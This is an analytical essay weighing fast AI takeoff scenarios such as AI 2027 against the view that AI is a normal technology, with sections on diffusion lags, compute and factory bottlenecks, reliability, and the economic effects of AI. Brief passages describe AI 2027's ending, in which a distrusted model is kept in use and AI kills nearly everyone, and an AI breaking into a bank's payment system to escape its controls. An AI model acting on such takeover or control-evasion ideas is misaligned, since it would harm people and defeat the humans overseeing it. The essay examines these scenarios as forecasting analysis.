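# How fast could AGI change the world? Testing rapid-automation scenarios against diffusion, bottleneck and reliability objections

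## What the rapid scenarios claim and what their critics dispute

A rapid-automation scenario is a story with specific dates in which AI takes over AI research and then, within a few years, most other work. *AI 2027* is the most detailed one, a month-by-month forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published on 3 April 2025. In the same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it throughout.

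Part of the dispute comes from the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as people. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) defines it similarly, as technology that can carry out complex knowledge work at or above human level. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint essay by members of both camps, sets a stricter standard. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does so faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence goes further, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. A system that matched the typical professional at nearly everything would meet the loose definition of AGI but not the strict one, so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" means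 little unless its author specifies the definition.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps on its own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually build one by connecting a general-purpose model to a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and the user gives it a goal in ordinary language. For example, an agent asked to book a flight opens the airline's website and tries to book it, rather than explaining how to do so as a chatbot would.

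### The chain of events

The scenarios share the same four steps. First, AI agents take over programming. AI then takes over the rest of AI research, including the choice of what to study. In the third step, called recursive self-improvement, AI research produces better AI, which does better research, until the result is superintelligence. Finally, superintelligence rebuilds the economy and its physical industry.

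*AI 2027* follows this chain through a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that is months ahead of its rivals. The agents of 2025 are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI. A model called Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. Its successor, Agent-3, takes over all coding in March, and the remaining milestones follow within the year.

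| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's share of AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the cognitive work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
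| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The first date is based on the growth of AI models' "time horizon", the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that the time horizon on coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues reasoned that if this growth kept speeding up, models would by March 2027 complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person years. They then used their judgement to adjust for the gap between METR's tasks and real work, and got a range of dates, with 2027 among the most likely years.

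They estimated the later dates differently. For each step between milestones, they estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then divided that time by how much AI would be speeding up the work by then. To take an invented example, a step that would take human researchers five years takes six months at ten times the speed. Each milestone speeds up the research needed for the next, which is how they get from superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. Kokotajlo and colleagues also point out that if ordinary science would run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, a laboratory working a hundred times faster would do so in 18 to 37 days.

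Almost all of this happens inside one company, OpenBrain, which reserves its best models for its own research. The public gets only a cheaper version, in July 2027, when the company announces that it has achieved AGI. Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, describes the result in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* as "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged". The scenario does not require hospitals, banks or factories to have adopted much AI before that point.

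In AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans factory construction and the usual regulations don't apply. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The milestone dates come from the darker of the scenario's two endings. In that ending, a committee votes six to four in October 2027 to keep using a model that the company's own safety researchers distrust, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other ending, the company slows down and humans stay in control.

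Aschenbrenner (2024) had made a similar forecast ten months earlier in *Situational Awareness*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", based on trends in computing power, algorithmic efficiency and the conversion of chatbots into agents. He expected hundreds of millions of AGIs to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and superintelligence to follow by the end of the 2020s.

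### How firmly the authors hold the dates

*AI 2027* warns that it depicts "one of many possible futures", and the introduction to the printed edition concedes that much of it is guesswork. Its authors thought 2027 the most likely single year for strong AGI to arrive. Their medians, the years by which they gave it an even chance of having arrived, were 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, according to the joint essay in Asterisk. The medians can be later because someone can think 2027 more likely than any other single year and still put most of the probability on the years after it. Those medians moved later still during 2025, though Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, again expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

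AI 2027 acknowledges that its forecast is less certain after 2026. Through the end of that year, it mostly extrapolates trends in computing power and test scores. From 2027 on, the forecast depends on AI speeding up AI research. AI 2027 estimates that progress in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than it describes, so the events of those twelve months could take five years or ten weeks.

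The scenario makes two separate claims, one about when the chain begins and one about how fast it runs. If March 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, that would be evidence against the start date but little evidence about the speed. An objection to the scenario is most useful when it is specific about which step in the chain would take longer.

### Where the objections strike

The most familiar objection is that adoption will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, from diffusion, the spread of its use through society. Diffusion of a disruptive technology may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law, and better software does not speed up either. This objection applies to the last step in the scenario, the rebuilding of the economy. It applies much less to the earlier steps, because OpenBrain uses its coding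 agents itself and does not need other customers to adopt them.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a company can develop strong AGI without feedback from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in Asterisk that nobody will develop it in a laboratory, because building it requires a feedback loop with the real world, which sets the pace of that loop. If they are right, slow deployment would delay superintelligence itself as well as its effects. But if a company can get what it needs from simulated tasks and its own research, slow deployment would delay only the effects.

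Alexander separates two objections about scarcity, one concerning experiments and the other physical plant. Both involve a bottleneck, the input or step that limits a whole process however much the others improve. The first bottleneck is compute, the computing power used to train AI, run it and experiment on it. Researchers have to test new algorithms to learn which ones work, so a thousand AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips may spend their time waiting to use them. This objection applies to the acceleration from automated research to superintelligence. The second bottleneck is factories, machines and permits, and the objection based on it applies to the industrial link.

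The compute and factory bottlenecks would slow progress more together than separately. If both hold, better AI automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the extra chips make AI a little better again. This loop depends on construction, and Alexander says it would produce a gradual takeoff over decades. *AI 2027* predicts a faster one because it rejects the compute bottleneck. It attributes about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms rather than more computing power, and argues that better researchers should get more out of the same chips. Alexander and his co-authors also asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers and no additional compute. Most answered "somewhat faster", which Alexander thinks would compound into a takeoff of about a year. That is weak evidence for so large a conclusion. The scenario does allow for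 limited compute, which holds its 300,000 superhuman researchers to a fifty-fold speed-up, so the dispute is over how much the shortage would slow them. Alexander disagrees with his co-authors about factories, and is sceptical that automation could go as fast as the scenario describes.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that more chips won't speed up some experiments. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy comes from trials on people and institutions. Societies probably won't let anyone scale up these trials quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they shouldn't. This limits how quickly superintelligence could benefit the economy. The objection applies less to research on AI itself, where the experiments run on computers.

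An AI agent can do a task well on average and still occasionally fail in ways that no competent person would. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap and consider it a major barrier to useful agents. Even the *AI 2027* side accepts much of this. In the joint Asterisk essay, both camps wrote that they would not be much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought such flaws would last plausibly five years and probably no more than ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought they would last much longer.

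Unreliability could stall the rapid scenarios at the start or slow them at the end. If agents cannot finish long programming jobs without supervision, coding is not fully automated and the later steps do not begin. If businesses cannot trust agents, the economic effects arrive slowly. There is current evidence of the second problem: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries helped to write, lists reliability and security concerns among the leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents. Coding looks less exposed to unreliability. Both camps expect AI to be reliable enough for practical use wherever a person can reasonably check the work. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but there is no such quick test for a tax return or a hospital prescription.

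The last objection is that the scenario has many steps, and it comes true as told only if every step does. For example, if each of the four links had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, the whole chain would have about a 41 percent chance, and less if each link also had a deadline. *AI 2027* is open to this criticism because it calls its own task impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war. But the calculation is easy to misuse. The links are not independent, because a company that has a superhuman coder is far more likely to get a superhuman researcher. And many of the story's events, such as China's theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 or the committee's six-to-four vote, could turn out differently without much changing how fast AI improves.

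### A dispute about speed

Someone can accept all of these objections and still think AI is an important technology. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and in the Asterisk essay they allow that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they find it odd that a disappointing product launch would persuade people of their view.

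They also dispute more than the speed of change. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea, and they doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to it, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the systems and better design does not remove them. A critic who worries only about chip supply or hospital procurement need not accept either claim.

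Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also concede in Asterisk that AI short of strong AGI behaves broadly like a normal technology. When it automates one part of a job, people move to another part, some other step becomes the bottleneck, and industries hand over tasks slowly as they come to trust the results. But they deny that this pattern would continue once a system can learn the next task as readily as a person can. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI is built and deployed within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

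## Dating the capability and its economic effect separately

A forecast about AI usually contains two dates. One is when a system becomes able to do some kind of work. The other is when its doing that work changes economic output, employment or the balance of power between states. Scenarios often run the two together, and a reader can separate them by treating the later date as a sum:

*date of impact = date of capability + product lag + adoption lag*

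The product lag is the time a company needs to turn a capable model into something customers can use, at a price they will pay. The adoption lag is the time after that before enough people and organisations have taken up the product, and reorganised their work around it, for the economic effect to show. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same distinction in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can release a new model to hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users overnight, which cuts the product lag to almost nothing. But nearly a year after it released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

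In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander gives separate odds for AGI and for its economic effect. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2034. His "diffusion gap" runs from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives the gap a 25 percent chance of lasting less than three years and a 50 percent chance of lasting less than ten. If the two stages are independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by a gap of under three years is about 6 percent, and even then AI might not be doing half of those jobs until 2030. The 2027 figure therefore doesn't mean, as one commenter at Astral Codex Ten took it to, that knowledge-work employment should be collapsing by the end of that year.

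In a hypothetical case, two analysts agree that by 2030 AI will be able to settle ordinary insurance claims as well as a trained adjuster, but they disagree about when it will settle half of all claims. One allows a year to build a product and two more for insurers to switch to it, which gives 2033. The other allows three years to connect the model to insurers' old record systems and satisfy their auditors, and fifteen more for the industry to change its procedures, which gives 2048. Their forecasts are 15 years apart even though they agree on when AI will have the capability. If AI could do the work in 2028 instead, both forecasts would be two years earlier and the gap would be the same. To settle their disagreement, they would need evidence about insurers, such as how long the industry took to adopt its last big change in software.

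It isn't always obvious which term a delay belongs to. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel suspects that people blame slow diffusion for things the models cannot do. He argues that taking on an AI should be easier than hiring a person, because an AI can read a company's entire message archive in minutes and a firm can copy one that has already proved itself. Yet employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year. Patel hires people to pick the best clips from a transcript, because a model does a seven-out-of-ten job and he cannot coach it to improve as he would an employee.

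Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A lone developer can start using it immediately, but a large company takes months longer because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to plan the rollout. Both explanations can be right, for different kinds of work. The delay is in adoption if individuals get good results from a system that their employers have not yet approved, but if nobody can get good results from it, the forecaster has dated the capability too early.

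The lags may also shrink as AI improves. Alexander expects AGI to handle much of its own adoption, such as connecting itself to a firm's software and training the staff. He also gives even odds that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within four years of AGI, so he thinks a far better system will probably arrive before the first has finished spreading. Regulation is harder for AI to speed up, and it accounts for almost all the probability he puts on a gap of more than ten years. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years passing through American or European regulation, and he thinks a surge of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm the system unless governments reform it.

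### Where the forecasters stand

The forecasters disagree about both dates, and they also choose different effects to date.

| Forecaster | Capability | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence in December 2027 | Rapid construction of robots and factories during 2028 |
| Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a data center", at roughly even odds within one to three years of February 2026 | Trillions of dollars in AI revenue before 2030 |
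| Alexander | AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, at even odds by 2034 | AI doing half of those jobs, at even odds within ten more years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People still better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years | Gradual change over decades |

Amodei uses "country of geniuses" to mean AI that is at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners and can do any work a person does at a computer. He expects it to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast", with the trillions in revenue following one or two years after the capability, or possibly five. He therefore expects a slower impact than *AI 2027* predicts, but a far faster one than Narayanan and Kapoor do, whose 50-year expectation comes from the joint essay in Asterisk.

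Amodei's milestone is also easier to reach than Alexander's. Two trillion dollars of revenue is 4 percent of the $50 trillion that Patel says employers pay in wages. Even if each dollar spent on AI replaces several dollars of labour, AI earning that much would still be doing far less than half of all knowledge work. Amodei could therefore be right about revenue in 2029 and Alexander right that the larger change takes until the 2040s.

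### Whether research or ordinary work comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to automate most ordinary work before it takes over research, whereas *AI 2027* puts research first. They give their reasons in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

Erdil and Barnett start from how little research and development contributes to growth today. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and they credit public and private research with about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. About half came from more equipment per worker, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. They estimate that 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times the effect of 1 percent more research.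 Anyone who owned AI that could do every job would therefore create more value by using most of it for ordinary work rather than research.

Erdil and Barnett also think research is hard to automate separately from other work. A US occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. Others involve handling tissue samples, operating laboratory equipment or directing long studies. AI that could do all of this could also do most routine jobs, so they expect several highly visible waves of job automation before science speeds up dramatically. They also doubt that AI research could accelerate for long without more chips.

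According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expects AI to drive substantial economic growth within 10 to 15 years, and Erdil in 30 to 35 years or more. Much of that difference is over when the capability will arrive. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil estimated that AI able to do all remote work was about 30 years away.

The productivity figures are good evidence about where most of the money will come from, but weaker evidence about what AI will automate first. Economists estimate such effects from an economy in which the number of researchers changes slowly, whereas AI could multiply that number by thousands. Erdil and Barnett themselves accept that AI used only for research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Medical scientists are also a poor stand-in for AI researchers, who do most of their work on computers.

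A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives several reasons why AI companies might automate their own research early. Researchers are expensive, the companies understand the work and hold records of it, and regulators mostly leave it alone. Mistakes also do less harm than in surgery, because a researcher can try many bad ideas to find one good one. The early signs fit this account. Amodei wrote that by June 2026 AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies. But writing code is only part of research, and Erdil and Barnett's argument is about the whole job.

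### The three groups that matter most

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of change and that cautious ones, such as hospitals, matter much less. The group's *AI 2027* scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and militaries. The paper argues that slow adoption elsewhere would not stop AI companies from reaching superintelligence, which could then help persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. It concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where it has to build robots and refit factories.

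Their evidence is strongest for the AI companies, which already use their own latest models. For governments, they cite a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. But using a chatbot to tidy a memo is very different from suspending planning rules on an AI's advice. For militaries, they cite $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies, more than a year before the equivalent event in *AI 2027*. The contracts show that the military is buying AI early, but not how much stronger AI will make it.

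### Which effects need wide adoption

The three-group argument works best for the speed of AI research, since a company can use its own models without having any customers. But it needs customers to pay for the computers. Amodei told Patel that a company which used all its computing power for training would have no revenue, and so could not raise money or buy more computing power the following year. Companies also have to commit to data centres a year or two ahead. He said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power for $1 trillion in annual revenue and earned $800 billion. So slow adoption can limit how much computing power a company has when its research begins to accelerate. Once the acceleration has begun, the nine months that *AI 2027* allows between a superhuman coder and superintelligence are too short for weak sales to have much effect, because the company would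 mostly use chips it had already ordered. But an acceleration lasting five years would need several more rounds of investment, and investors would want to see sales.

Military power does not depend on wide adoption either, at least where software is enough. A state could use AI for cyberattacks even if no hospital or insurer had adopted it. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* argues that automating a few strategic fields, such as chip design and weapons research, could increase a country's power more than broad automation would, even if it added less to economic output. Physical weapons take longer to build. Amodei warns of a fully automated drone army, but a state would have to manufacture the drones, and would then face the industrial barriers that the AI Futures Project concedes.

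A large rise in GDP, by contrast, requires AI to spread through much of the economy, because GDP counts the output of every industry. If AI tripled the output of an industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy, and prices and all other output stayed the same, GDP would rise by 4 percent once. Growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, which Amodei thinks possible, would require large gains across many industries. He worries that growth could be very uneven, at perhaps 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places connected to it, with little change elsewhere. The three-group argument can support a fast rise in GDP only if superintelligence then removes the barriers in other industries.

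Employment can take longer still to change, because a firm may adopt AI and keep its staff. Amodei said AI was already writing 90 percent of the code at Anthropic, but this was very different from needing 90 percent fewer programmers. Even when AI can do all of today's programming tasks, he expects people to move to higher-level work for a time before demand for them falls. New companies could shorten the delay. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarises Amodei's argument that if established firms are slow to use AI, start-ups with far fewer employees may replace them. Jobs could then disappear at firms that had barely adopted AI.

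The order of these effects changes what we can conclude from stable employment. If Erdil and Barnett are right, mass automation of ordinary jobs comes before any dramatic acceleration in research, so stable employment suggests that the acceleration is still some way off. In *AI 2027*, research accelerates first, so stable employment would not suggest that superintelligence is far off.

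## Testing the claim that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect employment to change slowly even if AI research speeds up. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" in three senses. First, they describe today's AI as a tool and find it unhelpful to think of it as a humanlike intelligence. Second, they predict that this will stay true for the foreseeable future and that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. Third, they argue that people should keep control of AI as they would of any tool, which they think requires no drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

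Someone can accept one sense and reject another. The description could be right about the AI of 2025 even if the prediction is wrong about the AI of 2035, and neither determines what governments should do. The prediction matters most for judging a rapid-automation scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor offer it as their median expectation, without probabilities, and say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, but most of the reasons they give for it can be tested.

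### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a technical advance to its economic effect into four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation is the development of products that use them. In a World Bank talk of the same name, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the main things that slow it down.

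| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps people at work | Unreliability and the last steps of making a product usable |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
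| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The limit on invention is the least certain of these. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades. They also cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that produce more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that this finding "perhaps" applies to AI. AI researchers do publish a great many papers, and one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of a decade.

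The argument in "AI as Normal Technology" is meant to hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because it depends on a loop between innovation and diffusion. People use a product, discover its faults and other uses, and reorganise their work. Developers then build something better suited to the new arrangement. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and jobs around the production line, nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, and a better motor would not have spared them that redesign.

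### Self-driving cars and AlphaZero

A believer in rapid automation could reply that a sufficiently general AI would need no product development. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this possibility using a "ladder of generality" in computing. Each rung reduces the effort needed to make a computer do a new task and increases the number of tasks within reach. Programmers once had to work out the rules for every task, but machine learning let them supply examples instead. A developer can now build a translation app with little work by using a large language model. The top rung would be an AI that does everything as soon as someone switches it on.

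"AI as Normal Technology" argues that this trend breaks down for tasks that are hard to simulate and where mistakes are costly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, started with little more than the rules of chess and became better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced data for improving the software further. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing.

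Office work has a milder version of the problem. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, so AI may have to learn it on the job, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Firms may also refuse to share their data with AI companies, so a developer cannot simply run thousands of these loops at once.

Another of their examples is less convincing now. In 2025 they noted that social media companies use general models to recommend posts but still need around a million lines of other code, much of it written by hand. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, replies that models increasingly write such code themselves, and says Claude Code wrote about 90 percent of its own code. The surrounding code is a much smaller obstacle if people no longer have to write it. Unwritten knowledge is still an obstacle, since a model that writes excellent code may not know why accountants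 at a firm ignore one of its procedures.

### How much better learning would help

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive within months with only occasional practice, and that some can drive after 10 to 20 hours. If AI takes decades, the group argues, that is probably because it learns less than people do from the same amount of data. In the group's view, the argument for long feedback loops assumes that AI will never become more data-efficient than it is now, or at least never more than people are. The group sees no reason for that assumption and expects data efficiency to improve with more compute, better algorithms and AI's own help. It makes the same argument about knowledge of society, since ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from.

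The comparison is a little generous, because a teenager has had sixteen years of experience of the physical world before the first lesson. It still shows that the delay need not be two decades. But learning is only part of the delay. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra separates the time spent waiting for data from people's reluctance to be test subjects while a system's bugs are being fixed. Learning from less data shortens the wait, but people may still be reluctant.

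Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. A car that learned to drive in 20 hours would still have to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before its record alone showed, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe. A hundred test cars each driving 100,000 miles a year would take 30 years, and ten thousand would take about four months. The delay therefore depends on how many cars regulators allow on the road before the evidence is in. Regulators could also accept other evidence, such as simulations or minor crashes, so the delay is partly their choice.

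The group's reply is much more persuasive for AI research, where experiments run on computers and don't need human subjects. The main issue there is whether AI can learn unfamiliar work from a few examples. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that language models can already do this from examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks, and they doubt that a single breakthrough would extend the ability to all tasks.

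The two sides also disagree about what "gradual" implies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation's role in AI development to grow slowly, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but says that continuous growth can still be extremely fast. For example, a quantity that doubles every four months grows without a jump, but is eight times larger after one year and 512 times larger after three. We can therefore infer little from the absence of a jump about whether the change will take three years or thirty.

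### What test scores show about jobs

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor say this reveals very little about whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which language models are good at, and neglects skills that are harder to test. They call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people use it to measure.

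Narayanan and Kapoor think tests of AI systematically favor tasks that are easy to score over tasks that matter more in practice. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because each request has a right answer. Automating legal filings would change the profession far more, but filings are hard to score because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Forecasts can have the same flaw. The forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and its users gave it a 95 percent chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build the product and test it with professionals. As of 2025, such studies generally found modest benefits, mostly from helping people rather than replacing them, although some copywriters and translators had already lost their jobs.

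Radiology is a useful case because AI did improve at it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan reports that the profession is projected to grow for decades, and that this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified an ability at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If so, a job can remain secure even when AI scores well on its tasks, and we can't infer job security from AI's scores or the reverse.

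Poor tests can also hide progress. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Writing in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that Google had not released the code, and that students often build simple operating systems, so the agents might have copied one. But they accepted that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They want independent researchers to run more projects like this because benchmarks can't practically cover such long tasks.

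### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They reject the intelligence scale, running from mice to humans to machines, that many arguments about superintelligence start from. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They consider AI another such tool and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

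Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing, probably without limit. They recognise the danger that growing capability will give AI systems more power, which would then lead to a loss of human control. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it will use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining the power. Narayanan told the podcast Hard Fork that power is a property of both the system and its environment, and "that environment is something that we control" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). A bank, for example, can let an AI draft payments without letting it send them. This works only as long as the AI can't break into the payment system, so the bank's control depends partly on how capable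 the AI is.

The AI Futures Project finds the criticism of "intelligence" as a concept unhelpful. It cites a partly joking paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a person, since size can mean height, weight or volume. A jumbo jet is larger than a person by any of these measures, and an AI could be so much more capable than people that the choice of measure would not matter. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power. Powerful people are seldom the cleverest, but they hire physicists, and an AI could also hire people.

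The same critique objects that Narayanan and Kapoor win the argument by definition when they compare AI with people who use AI, because every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. The former chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but according to the critique, the human contributed nothing by about 2013.

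Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, where fast calculation is decisive, but they think few real tasks resemble it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance causes most of the remaining error in forecasting and that good human teams are already close to the limit of accuracy.

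*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that these predictions are already false or soon will be, and gives examples of other tasks where human performance was far from the limit. Human accuracy at predicting protein structure levelled off at about 40 percent, while DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. AI has also proved new mathematical results that people had worked on for years. These cases show that more tasks resemble chess than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, but they don't directly test the predictions about elections or persuasion.

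The AI Futures Project notes that the best human forecasting has kept improving since the 1980s, as researchers identified unusually good forecasters and found better ways to combine their estimates, and asks why progress should stop at the current record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 restatement, that they never meant a fixed limit. They argue that better polling would help everyone and that people could learn from AI's research on forecasting. That is reasonable, but it makes their prediction harder to refute unless someone specifies in advance which tools the human team may use.

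### Work as the control of AI

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI will take over many tasks and people will spend more time directing and checking it. They compare this to industrialisation. Most jobs once involved manual labour, but many factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. People would also have to specify what they want, which is a large part of the effort in commissioning software.

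Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a person to approve every action an AI system takes, because approvals would become a formality or remove too much of the system's benefit. They propose other controls, mostly drawn from existing engineering. An operator can audit a system before using it, give it access only to the data it needs, make its actions reversible, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a safety threshold.

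"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that market forces will be the main reason firms keep AI under control, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. Self-driving cars support this prediction. Waymo, which the paper describes as cautious, pulled ahead of Cruise and Uber, whose safety records were worse. The paper also gives a counterexample, social media, where companies have had less reason to be careful because it is hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm. The prediction is therefore more convincing for work where mistakes are visible and hurt the firm that makes them.

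It is also a prediction about the kind of work people will do, not how much of it there will be. If one supervisor with AI could do the work of fifty people, most of the remaining work might be control, but very few people would be employed to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that AI has not yet automated, and the value of automated tasks to fall. *AI is Not Normal Technology* asks what tasks would be left once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, though it largely accepts that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035.

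### What the authors have conceded since

The restatement reduces the thesis to a causal claim. A long chain of events separates an improvement in AI from its impact on society, people can intervene along the way, and many of the obstacles lie outside AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology to anyone who shares their outlook.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it, while the AI Futures Project expected it within two to ten years. The footnote is hard to reconcile with their advice that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. By their own reasoning, a breakthrough that brought recursive self-improvement closer should make people more sceptical,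 even if a better chatbot need not.

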